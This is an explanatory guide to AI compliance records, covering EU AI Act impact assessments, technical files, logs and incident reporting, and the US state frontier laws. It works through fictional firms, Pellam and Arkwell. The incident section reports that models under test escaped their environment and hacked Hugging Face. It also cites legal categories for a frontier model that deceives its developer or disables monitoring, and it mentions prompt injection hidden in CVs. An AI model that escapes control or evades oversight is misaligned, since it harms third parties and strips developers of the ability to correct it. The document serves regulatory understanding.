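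The duty falls on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives healthcare, education and housing as examples of public services, so a private hospital could be covered. Dunmore, the grocery chain, does not have to carry out the assessment, although it uses the same tool and turns down the same kind of applicant. National law might extend the duty to some employers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that member states may demand more of public-sector deployers, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers.

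Copying Pellam's 0.92 would be a mistake, even though Article 27 lets Halvern rely on a provider's existing assessment "in similar cases". Pellam measured the ratio at a cut-off of 70, which 18% of men passed, but Halvern's recruiters read from the top and may stop much earlier. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both sexes, the small difference in average scores that gives 0.92 at Pellam's cut-off gives about 0.88 if only the top 5% of men get through and 0.85 if only the top 1% do. Halvern would need to calculate the ratio at the point where its recruiters stop reading.

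Article 27 has no test of acceptability like the one in Article 9. Halvern has to describe the risks and its plans for dealing with them, but the article doesn't require it to give up the tool if the risks are too high. HUDERIA's zero questions would be a sensible addition because they raise that possibility directly.

### The frontier developer's version

Arkwell's record concerns far rarer and larger harms. The frontier AI framework that the Illinois General Assembly requires must describe Arkwell's approach to ten topics:

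1. using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
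6. revising the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company internally so that these processes happen;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

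The act leaves the substance of the framework to the developer. It does not list dangerous capabilities or set a level at which Arkwell must stop. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework can face the civil penalties described earlier. This gives developers a reason to draft vaguely, since a promise to "take appropriate measures" is hard to break.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the record into a framework and a Safety and Security Model Report. The framework contains the developer's standing rules for identifying, analysing and accepting systemic risks. The model report applies those rules to one model, and describes the model, the risks identified, the evaluations and their results, the mitigations, and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories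 review the framework at least every twelve months and send the model report to the AI Office before they put the model on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

The Code is voluntary. The Code's chairs describe it as one way for a provider to comply with the Act, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. A company that doesn't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks, and show by other means that it does so. Developers that want a starting point can use a free template from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The template has headings for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, allocating responsibility, and estimating when future models will reach higher risk tiers.

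A capability threshold plays the same role as Pellam's 0.80. Suppose Arkwell is worried that its next model could carry out cyberattacks. Its record could place the model in the upper tier if, working alone, it breaks into at least three of ten simulated company networks. Before testing, Arkwell writes down this definition and why it thinks a model at this level could cause catastrophic damage. It also sets a safety margin, treating two successes as reaching the tier, because testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. Arkwell then records what it will do if the model reaches the tier (say, restrict access and strengthen protection of the weights), who decides, and when it expects a model to get there. In the test the model breaks into one network, and Arkwell records that result with the date, the model version and the tools the model could use.

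CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that under the Code such tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and defined in advance. The provider chooses how much risk is acceptable, but it cannot quietly raise its tolerance just before a release. This constraint is weaker over time than for any one model, because Arkwell can revise the tiers before the next model. Anyone checking the record should therefore compare the old version with the new one. Arkwell's test is also much less directly linked to the harm than Pellam's. The selection ratio measures something close to the harm itself, whereas Arkwell has to argue from ten simulated break-ins to a billion dollars of damage.

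### The box-ticking objection

Sceptics object that records like these become a box-ticking exercise, because the company picks its own threshold, runs its own test and judges its own residual risk. For a hiring tool, the AI Act also lets the provider do its own conformity assessment, so perhaps nobody outside Pellam will read the file until something goes wrong. Candour is also risky, because the complete entry above gives a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence that Pellam put off a feasible fix, while the one-line entry gives them almost none. A company with forty staff could reasonably decide to write as little as possible and use the time saved to improve the tool.

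Keeping a good record can change a decision before anyone outside reads it. A product manager who has to write and sign "rejected, because it would cost three months' sales" may well choose to retrain the model after all. A threshold fixed in February also makes a bad result in March harder to explain away. Leaving the record blank is less safe than it seems, since the provider has to be able to show that it complied, and an empty file is itself a breach that can be fined.

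The objection is strongest against forms that require only ratings and a tick, and much weaker against entries with numbers someone else can check. Nobody can settle the matter from results under Article 9 yet, because the duty applies only from December 2027. Until then, Pellam can run a simple check by giving the entry, the 4,000 test applications and the tool to an engineer who had no part in writing the entry, and seeing whether she also gets 0.92.

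## Writing and maintaining the technical documentation

An engineer who wants to repeat Pellam's bias test needs the 4,000 applications and must know which version of Shortlister produced the 0.92, which version of Arkwell's language model it ran on, and with what settings. Those versions and settings belong in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, Pellam must write this documentation before the first sale, keep it up to date, and make it clear and complete enough for an authority to judge from it whether the tool complies.

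### What goes in the file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents under nine points. These are required only "as applicable", so Pellam can omit the photographs of the product's exterior. The table groups the items by how someone outside the company could use them.

| Annex IV point | What the provider writes down | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, version and its relation to earlier versions, software and hardware needed, instructions for use | Whether the version in the file is the one on sale, and whether customers use it for the stated purpose |
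| 2(a)–(c) | Development steps, including any supplier's model; design choices with their reasons and trade-offs; architecture and computing resources | What the tool optimises for, and whether that is a sensible stand-in for what customers want |
| 2(d) | Where the data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them | Whether the people in the training data resemble the people the tool now scores |
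| 2(e), 3 | Human oversight needed; limits; accuracy for specific groups; foreseeable unintended outcomes | Whether a recruiter has enough information to overrule a score |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance | Whether a later update stayed within the plan |
| 2(g), 4 | Test methods, data and metrics, and why the metrics fit; test logs and reports, dated and signed | Whether the test came before the sale, who vouched for it, and whether a rerun gives the same result |
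| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Whether they cover known attacks, such as instructions to the model hidden in a CV |
| 5 | The risk management system | Whether the recorded risks match the weaknesses in the test reports |
| 6 | Changes over the system's life | Which version a customer could have been using on a given day |
| 7, 8 | Standards applied, or the provider's own solutions; a copy of the declaration of conformity | Who declared that the tool complies, and on what basis |
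| 9 | The plan for monitoring the tool after release | Whether anyone compares customers' results with the original tests |

The signed test reports are probably the most valuable item, because they link each result to a version, a date and a person. But Annex IV requires descriptions and reports, not a copy of the model or the test data, so Pellam could keep a complete file for years and still be unable to run version 1.0 again. It should also store a frozen copy of each version it sells, together with the test set.

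The Commission was going to impose a template for the monitoring plan. In 2026, the European Union dropped the mandatory template and asked the Commission to issue guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

### The simplified form

Pellam and small mid-caps may use the simplified form mentioned earlier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), small mid-caps have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

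A firm that takes the option must use the Commission's form rather than write its own short version. The form changes how a firm presents the Annex IV elements but does not remove any of them, so Pellam still has to know where its data came from and test the tool.

Pellam assesses its own tool, so it gains little from the guarantee that notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems, will accept the form. A national authority may still read the file and can ask for whatever else it needs to establish that Shortlister complies.

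### An extract from Shortlister's file

Some of the entries for the first version might look like this.

| Point | Entry for Shortlister 1.0 |
|---|---|
| 1(a) Purpose and version | Scores applications from 0 to 100 to help recruiters decide whom to interview. Not for rejecting applicants unread. First version, released 10 April 2028 |
| 2(a) Supplied model | Arkwell language model, version of 12 January 2028, which Pellam fine-tuned. Pellam has no bias test results from Arkwell |
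| 2(b) Optimises for | Agreement with recruiters' past decisions to interview. Assumes that those decisions were sound; Pellam has not tested the assumption |
| 2(d) Data | 9,000 applications to three employers, 2021–2026, each labelled "interviewed" or "not interviewed". Names and photographs removed. 5,000 for training, of which 350 had a career gap of over a year; 4,000 kept back for testing |
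| 2(f) Planned change | One retraining by September 2028, adding applications with career gaps. Release only if the women-to-men ratio is at least 0.80 and a gap costs no more than two points |
| 2(g) Tests | Ratio 0.92 at a cut-off of 70. Version 1.0, 6 March 2028, report signed by the head of engineering. Data, code and settings stored together under one reference number |
| 3 Limits | A gap of over a year costs about six points. No separate selection ratio for applicants with gaps |

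The entries on data and design suggest a cause for the career-gap penalty. Pellam trained the tool to imitate recruiters and gave it only 350 examples of people with long gaps. If the recruiters tended to pass those people over, the tool learned to do the same. The risk entry records the penalty, but readers need the technical file to see where to look for a remedy.

The retraining misses its September date. By the time Pellam releases it in December, Dunmore's interviews have already shown the harm to returning parents. The change entry might read:

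| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.1, released 4 December 2028; replaces 1.0 |
| Reason | Planned retraining, three months late; few returning parents interviewed at Dunmore by October |
| Changed | 1,200 more training applications with career gaps, which two recruiters assessed without seeing any dates |
| Unchanged | Purpose, interface, Arkwell model version |
| Results on the original 4,000 applications | Women to men: 0.92 before, 0.97 after. Gap to no gap: 0.55 before, 0.89 after. Cost of a gap: six points before, one after |
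| Results on 1,000 new applications | Gap to no gap: 0.86, from only 100 applicants with gaps |
| Substantial modification? | No. The file for 1.0 planned this retraining, and 1.1 meets the limits set there |
| Also updated | Instructions for use, risk entry, test report |
| Customers | Halvern moves to 1.1 on 11 December; Dunmore is still on 1.0 |
| Signed | Head of engineering (named) |

Pellam ran both versions on the same applications, so the improvement cannot come from an easier test. Version 1.1 shortlisted 62 of the 400 applicants with gaps (15.5%) and 630 of the other 3,600 (17.5%), a ratio of 0.89. But Pellam knew which fault that test set had exposed and retrained with it in mind, so the new applications are a fairer check. However, there are too few of them, with only 100 people in the smaller group. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.86 ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.4,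 so Pellam should plan a larger test.

The line about customers is easy to leave out, but it matters because two versions are in use for at least a week. A complaint from a Dunmore applicant in mid-December concerns version 1.0, regardless of which version Pellam's website now describes.

### Who gets to see what

The public sees only the parts of this file that Pellam enters in the EU's database of high-risk systems. An authority can demand the documentation with a reasoned request and must keep it confidential. Halvern and Dunmore receive the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also give its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". This is clearly appropriate for Shortlister, since a recruiter who does not know about the six-point penalty cannot correct for it.

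Arkwell writes a separate set of documents for its model. Annex XI lists what Arkwell must keep ready for regulators, and Annex XII lists what it must give to firms that build on the model. The Annex XI minimum applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*. Free and open-source models are exempt from both annexes unless they pose systemic risk.

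| Information about the model | Regulators | Firms building on it | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, acceptable uses, release date, licence, input and output types | Yes, on request | Yes | Partly, under the US state laws |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes, on request | Yes | No duty |
| How to integrate the model | Yes, on request | Yes, with maximum input and output sizes | No duty |
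| Training data: type, origin, curation | Yes, on request, with amounts and checks for bias | In outline | A summary of the training content |
| Training method and reasons for design choices | Yes, on request | No | No duty |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes, on request | No | No duty |
| Evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing (systemic-risk models only) | Yes, on request | No | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, under the US state laws |

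The Code of Practice combines the two annexes into a single Model Documentation Form. Each item has boxes showing whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, the Code's term for firms such as Pellam. Companies that sign the Code commit to keeping the form current and to answering a downstream provider's request for further information within fourteen days, barring exceptional circumstances. The Code encourages them to consider publishing parts of the form but doesn't require it.

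*The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Commission sent several model providers its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. The requests covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release.

Annex XII entitles Pellam to know the model's licence and how long a document the model can read, but not evaluation results such as how it treats people with career gaps. Arkwell may never have tested that. If it has, Pellam's best route to the results is the written agreement that the two companies must sign under Article 25(4).

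### From datasheets to system cards

Standard documents of this kind are less than ten years old. In 2018, *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed datasheets modelled on those for electronic components. A datasheet answers a fixed list of questions, such as why and how the data were collected, who is in them and what uses to avoid. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, followed in 2019. A model card was a page or two long, and its main innovation was to break test results down by group, so that good average accuracy could not hide poor accuracy for, say, darker-skinned women. Annex IV borrows from both papers, using the word "datasheets" and requiring accuracy figures for specific groups.

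System cards came later, once developers were selling products that combined a model with filters and other safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 in March 2023 ran to about sixty pages, and some cards for frontier models now run well past a hundred. Many of the extra pages cover dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour during testing. The Illinois General Assembly lets a developer use a system card or model card as its transparency report if it contains the required information. Large developers must also supply the risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

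Studies of such documents have mostly found them patchy. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face model cards and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. It then used language models to score 50 models' documents against a checklist based partly on Annex IV. A few frontier companies scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The biggest gaps concerned deceptive behaviour, made-up answers and child safety.

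*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) is closer to Pellam's problem. It examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 later evaluations. Developers' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias more broadly and rigorously.

All three studies rely on public documents, so they reveal little about the confidential files that regulators will receive. They also mainly measure whether information is present, so a false statement about the training data would score as well as a true one. Checking accuracy requires access to the model and the data.

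### Logs

A log is the record that Shortlister makes automatically as it runs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events throughout its life. These events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The article lists actual fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Pellam has no such list to follow and must choose its own fields. A useful log would hold these for every application:

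- the time, the vacancy and a code in place of the applicant's name;
- the versions of Shortlister and of Arkwell's model;
- the main facts that the tool extracted, such as "gap: 14 months";
- the score and the rank;
- whether a recruiter opened the application or overruled the score, and which recruiter.

Suppose 120 people apply to be a ward clerk at Halvern. The log shows that the recruiter opened the top 25 applications and stopped. An applicant with a 14-month gap scored 68 and came 31st, and six more points would have put her 19th. An investigator can conclude that the penalty probably kept the recruiter from opening her application, but not that it kept her from getting the job. To confirm that the gap caused the low score, the investigator would have to rerun the same version of the system on her application with the gap removed, which is another reason for Pellam to keep frozen copies.

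Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine the opposite situation. A forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a person, and the driver and safety representative have no record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or something else was at fault. The driver is then the easiest person to blame. The accident is hypothetical and the article argues for stronger rules on machinery, but a recruiter who trusted Shortlister's ranking could be blamed in much the same way.

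Both provider and deployer must keep logs, each "to the extent such logs are under their control". Most of the duty therefore falls on Pellam if Shortlister runs on Pellam's servers, and on Halvern if it runs on Halvern's. Pellam's instructions must describe, where relevant, how customers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The record can still have gaps, because the tool does not log what a recruiter does with the ranking after exporting it to a spreadsheet, and because Arkwell, as a model supplier, has no duty under these articles to log the requests that Shortlister sends it. Pellam has to log those requests itself or secure the logs by contract.

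Logs also help Halvern prove that its human oversight is real. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as evidence. It suggests recording the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### When to update the file

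The AI Act gives no timetable for updating the technical file. In practice, five events should send Pellam back to it:

1. A new version. Even a small one needs a version number, a change entry and a fresh look at the test results.
2. A substantial modification. Pellam then has to repeat the conformity assessment before release, so it should write down why it does or doesn't consider a change substantial. The Commission planned guidance on where the line falls, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.
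3. New evidence of harm. Article 9 requires Pellam to feed what it learns after the sale into its risk management. If it has reason to think that the tool breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool immediately, and to inform its customers.
4. A change by a supplier, such as a new version of Arkwell's model.
5. A scheduled review. The Act does not require a yearly one for the file, but an annual date catches slow changes, such as a customer using the tool for a new kind of job.

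From 2028, the Illinois act requires Arkwell to review its frontier AI framework at least once a year. If Arkwell makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a new transparency report before or when it releases a substantially modified model.

### How long to keep it

| Record | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
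| Technical file, quality-management documents, declaration of conformity | Provider of a high-risk system | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Copy of the technical file and declaration | EU representative of a provider outside the EU | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | As long as the system's purpose calls for, and at least 6 months |
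| Model Documentation Form, including old versions | Signatories of the Code of Practice | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Unredacted audit report | Large frontier developer (Illinois) | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| Unredacted originals of other published documents | Frontier developer (Illinois) | 5 years |

The 2026 amendments do not change Articles 12, 18, 19 or 26, so the ten-year and six-month periods remain. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text with the same periods. Only the starting date changed, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* page shows. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same six-month minimum for deployers.

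Six months is a short time to keep a hiring tool's logs. In Ireland a rejected applicant normally has six months to bring a discrimination claim, and can get up to twelve with a good reason. If Halvern deletes its logs after six months, it could lose the evidence just as a claim arrives. A period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should therefore be at least a year, and longer once anyone has complained. Halvern can't keep the logs indefinitely, because they contain personal data and EU privacy law limits how long an employer may store it without a reason.

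It is also unclear when the ten-year period starts for an updated version, because the period runs from when "the system" goes on the market and the article does not specify whether version 1.1 counts as a new system. Pellam would be safest keeping each version's file for ten years from the last sale of that version. If Pellam goes bankrupt before the ten years end, national law determines how the file stays available.

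The Illinois retention periods can end at different times. Suppose Arkwell publishes a redacted transparency report in 2028 and keeps the model in use until 2035. It must keep the unredacted audit reports until 2040. But the act doesn't specify when the five-year period for other redacted documents begins. If it begins at publication, Arkwell could delete the unredacted transparency report in 2033, while the model is still in use.

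### How files go wrong

The most common failure is probably a document that describes a different model from the one in use. A similar mismatch affected test results when Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta advertised a high placing on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, but the placing belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version the public could download. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental version, but many readers missed it, and the downloadable model later ranked far lower. Pellam can guard against this by putting the same version identifier in the file, the test report and every line of the log. An authority that finds 1.0 in the file and 1.1 in the log can then tell within minutes that something is out of date.

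Results that nobody can reproduce are harder to prevent. Language models can give slightly different outputs to the same input, so an applicant who scores 70 on one run may score 69 on the next. If the first run shortlists 330 women and 360 men and the second shortlists 325 and 362, the ratio moves from 0.92 to 0.90 even though nobody made a mistake. Pellam should run the test several times, record the range of results, and write down beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce. It also needs to store the exact prompts and settings. A rerun that falls outside the range then points to a real change in the software, the data or the supplied model.

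Pellam's dependence on Arkwell creates a different problem. Arkwell might improve its model overnight, and Shortlister's test results would then describe a combination of model and code that no longer exists, even though Pellam hadn't changed its own code. It would help if the contract fixed the model version and required Arkwell to give notice before withdrawing it. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for contracts between providers and their suppliers, but those cover tools, services, components and processes, and the text doesn't mention AI models.

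Small firms are also tempted to paste a supplier's claims into their own file. A claim such as "The underlying model has been extensively tested for bias" is no use to a reader who cannot see the tests, and it may not hold for job applications. Pellam should separate what it tested itself from what Arkwell told it but it has not tested, as the entry on the supplied model does.

### What the file costs a small firm

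Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate that compliance adds between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. For Pellam, with a turnover of €4 million, that is between 0.6% and 1% of annual revenue. The technical documentation accounts for only part of this amount. The estimate was made before the duties applied, and there are no actual costs to compare it with yet.

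The expense of documentation matters less than which staff have to do it. At a company of forty, the people who can describe the training data would otherwise be improving the tool. Most of the cost is also the same whether a system has ten customers or ten thousand, which favours large vendors. The simplified form may reduce the time spent writing, but the testing will take just as long.

Pellam would use some of the file even if no authority asked for it. A new engineer can use the change entries to work out why version 1.1 behaves differently, and Pellam can use the test reports to answer questions that a public hospital group will ask before it signs a contract. When Dunmore complains in October, the entries on data and design save Pellam weeks of searching for the cause. A description of the hardware that a web-based hiring tool runs on is less obviously useful.

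The work seems reasonable for the parts tied to versions, data and tests, but doubtful for some of the rest. Pellam can reduce it by having its software produce the version numbers, test reports and change entries automatically with each release, and by keeping each descriptive item to a line or two. Reconstructing the file from memory the week before an inspection would take more work, and the file would lack the dated, signed results that make the rest believable.

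## Reporting an incident to the authorities

When an AI system does harm, the organisations behind it may have only days to tell an authority. The steps are much the same under each of the laws:

1. Notice the event, whether through a complaint, routine monitoring or an odd pattern in the logs.
2. Preserve the evidence. Stop any automatic deletion of logs, and save the exact version of the system and of any supplied model, with the prompts and settings.
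3. Decide whether the event meets the legal definition. Write down the answer, the reasons and the time, even if the answer is no.
4. Notify the right authority, with an incomplete report if necessary.
5. Investigate the cause.
6. Correct the system, and put things right for the people affected where that is still possible.
7. Amend the report when the cause is clear.

A quick repair can destroy evidence, so a provider should normally notify the authorities first. The AI Act's *Article 73* prohibits a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it has already told the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, changed settings and edited log files as examples of such alterations. The safest course is to stop using the system, save a copy, tell the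 authorities and then make the repair.

### What counts as an incident

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
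- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" extends coverage to systems that only advise. One example in the draft guidance is a recruitment tool that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, leaving the employer to consider only the rest. A malfunction can include performing worse than the technical documentation states, so the test results in Pellam's file can later count against it.

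Breaches of rights are the hardest category to apply. The Act uses the word "serious" for the other three kinds of harm but not for this one. Read literally, the Act would make a single discriminatory rejection reportable. The European Commission's draft guidance would limit reports to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", because authorities might otherwise receive many reports that need no action. This limit is sensible, but the draft gives no number for "large scale", and a court may not accept a condition that the Act doesn't contain. The final guidance was due by 2 August 2025. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

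The US state laws use a narrower term, critical safety incident. The Illinois General Assembly lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

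Only the deception category applies before anyone has suffered harm. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that the Illinois definitions closely track those of California and New York. A fall in share prices would not count towards California's billion-dollar threshold for property damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

| Event | Serious incident under Article 73? | Critical safety incident under the state laws? |
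|---|---|---|
| After an update, a hiring tool shortlists far fewer women than men | Probably, as a breach of rights | No |
| A system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack last, and the caller dies | Yes | No, unless the cause was loss of control of a frontier model |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, and nobody suffers an injury | No, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems | No |
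| A frontier model in everyday internal use hides its actions from its developer's monitoring | No | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), presumably because a loss of control counts only if it injures someone, and a cyberattack counts as catastrophic only at a very large scale.

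OpenAI disclosed the event itself, then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The state's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026) and sued it in November for lacking adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). A developer can therefore be sued over an event it had no duty to report.

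### Whom to tell, and by when

| Law and event | Who receives the report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: most serious incidents | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | At once when a link to the system is reasonably likely, and within 15 days | When the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident |
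| AI Act: a death | Same | At once when the provider suspects a link, and within 10 days | Same |
| AI Act: critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Same | At once, and within 2 days | Same |
| AI Act: deployer's own duty | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately, which the draft guidance reads as 24 hours | When the deployer identifies the incident |
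| Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, in the governor's summary of the law |
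| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | When the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| California and Illinois: imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | When the developer discovers the danger |

Davis Wright Tremaine lists the 24-hour rule among the core requirements that Illinois shares with California and New York. The ordinary deadlines differ by more than the day counts in the table, because the laws may start the clock at different points. Suppose Arkwell's engineers find signs in the logs on a Monday morning that a model switched off part of its monitoring. If those facts support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, Arkwell must report to Illinois by Thursday morning, even if its engineers still disagree about the cause. In California,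 Arkwell has fifteen days and could also argue that it "discovered" the incident only when it finished its analysis. A developer covered by both laws would be wise to work to the Illinois deadline everywhere.

The state reports can be very short. California's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Developers in California and Illinois may amend a report but don't have to. The EU requires an incomplete report to be followed by a complete one, but Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report. The Code of Practice is stricter and calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days after that.

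Under a rule the EU added in 2026, Arkwell would report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority if it sold a hiring tool built on its own model. Article 73 requires less reporting where other EU laws already require an equivalent report. For medical devices, and for many systems in sectors such as energy and water, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

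### The hiring-tool incident

In January 2029 Halvern moves to Shortlister 1.2, which runs on a newer version of Arkwell's model. On Monday 14 January 2030 a nurse complains that Halvern's recruiters passed her over for several posts while interviewing men with less experience. One complaint doesn't establish a serious incident, but it is enough reason to look. Halvern stops the deletion of its logs, notes the versions in use and counts whose applications its recruiters opened over the past year:

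Men: 1,200 ÷ 6,000 = 20%

Women: 900 ÷ 6,000 = 15%

Selection ratio: 15% ÷ 20% = 0.75

The recruiters would have opened another 300 women's applications if they had opened them at the same rate as men's. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.69 to 0.81, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The women may still have applied for more competitive posts, or their applications may have been weaker.

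Pellam can test this by running versions 1.1 and 1.2 on the same 12,000 applications, using stored copies so that it does not alter the live system. Suppose that with the old version, recruiters opening the same number of applications for each vacancy would have seen applications from 1,070 men and 1,030 women. That gives a ratio of 0.96, so the update is the likely cause.

| Date | What happens, or what is due |
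|---|---|
| Monday 14 January | The nurse complains. Halvern preserves its logs |
| Friday 18 January | Halvern finds the 0.75 ratio, stops using the ranking and treats the matter as a possible serious incident |
| Saturday 19 January | Halvern's 24 hours run out. It has told Pellam, and then the Irish market surveillance authority |
| Sunday 20 January | If Pellam still hasn't answered, Halvern takes over the provider's duty to report |
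| Monday 21 January | Pellam's two-day limit, if it learned on the 19th of a widespread infringement |
| Tuesday 22 January | Pellam's comparison makes the link likely, so it sends the Irish authority an initial report at once |
| Tuesday 29 January | The authority must have taken appropriate measures, seven days after Pellam's report |
| Saturday 2 February | Pellam's 15-day limit, counted from the day Halvern found the ratio |
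| Sunday 3 February | Pellam's 15-day limit, counted from the day Halvern told it |

The last two dates differ because Article 73 doesn't make clear when the deployer's knowledge starts the provider's reporting period. The phrase "where applicable" may refer only to a deployer that has taken over the reporting, but Pellam should plan for the earlier date. A very strict authority might count from the complaint, which would bring the deadline forward to 29 January. Pellam's report on the 22nd is in time under all of these readings.

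Whether the two-day limit applies depends on Pellam's other customers. Widespread infringements include cases where one operator's unlawful practice harms people's collective interests in at least three EU countries at once. Under the draft guidance, the infringement must also qualify as a serious incident. Pellam should therefore check every customer using version 1.2 as soon as Halvern calls.

Pellam may not have to report the incident. The draft's example is a tool that "excludes" candidates by gender, while Shortlister only ranked women lower, and Pellam could say that 300 applications at one hospital group are not "large scale". EU law also allows an employer to justify a practice that disadvantages women if it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. But Pellam should still report the incident and state these doubts, because it has found a large effect that its own update probably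 caused, and submitting an incomplete report has few drawbacks.

The career-gap penalty at Dunmore in 2028 was a harder case. EU law does not protect people with career gaps as a group, but if most of them were women, the penalty could have been indirect sex discrimination. Pellam needed at least a written decision on whether to report it.

After telling the authority, Pellam tests Halvern with pairs of applications that differ only in working hours. Version 1.2 deducts five points for part-time work, and version 1.1 deducts almost none. Pellam returns Halvern to version 1.1 with the older Arkwell model, and Halvern ranks the applicants for open vacancies again. Pellam then sends the complete report and tells Arkwell, which may have to report to the AI Office about its model. The Irish authority must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the national authorities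 must notify the Commission. None of the three state laws applies.

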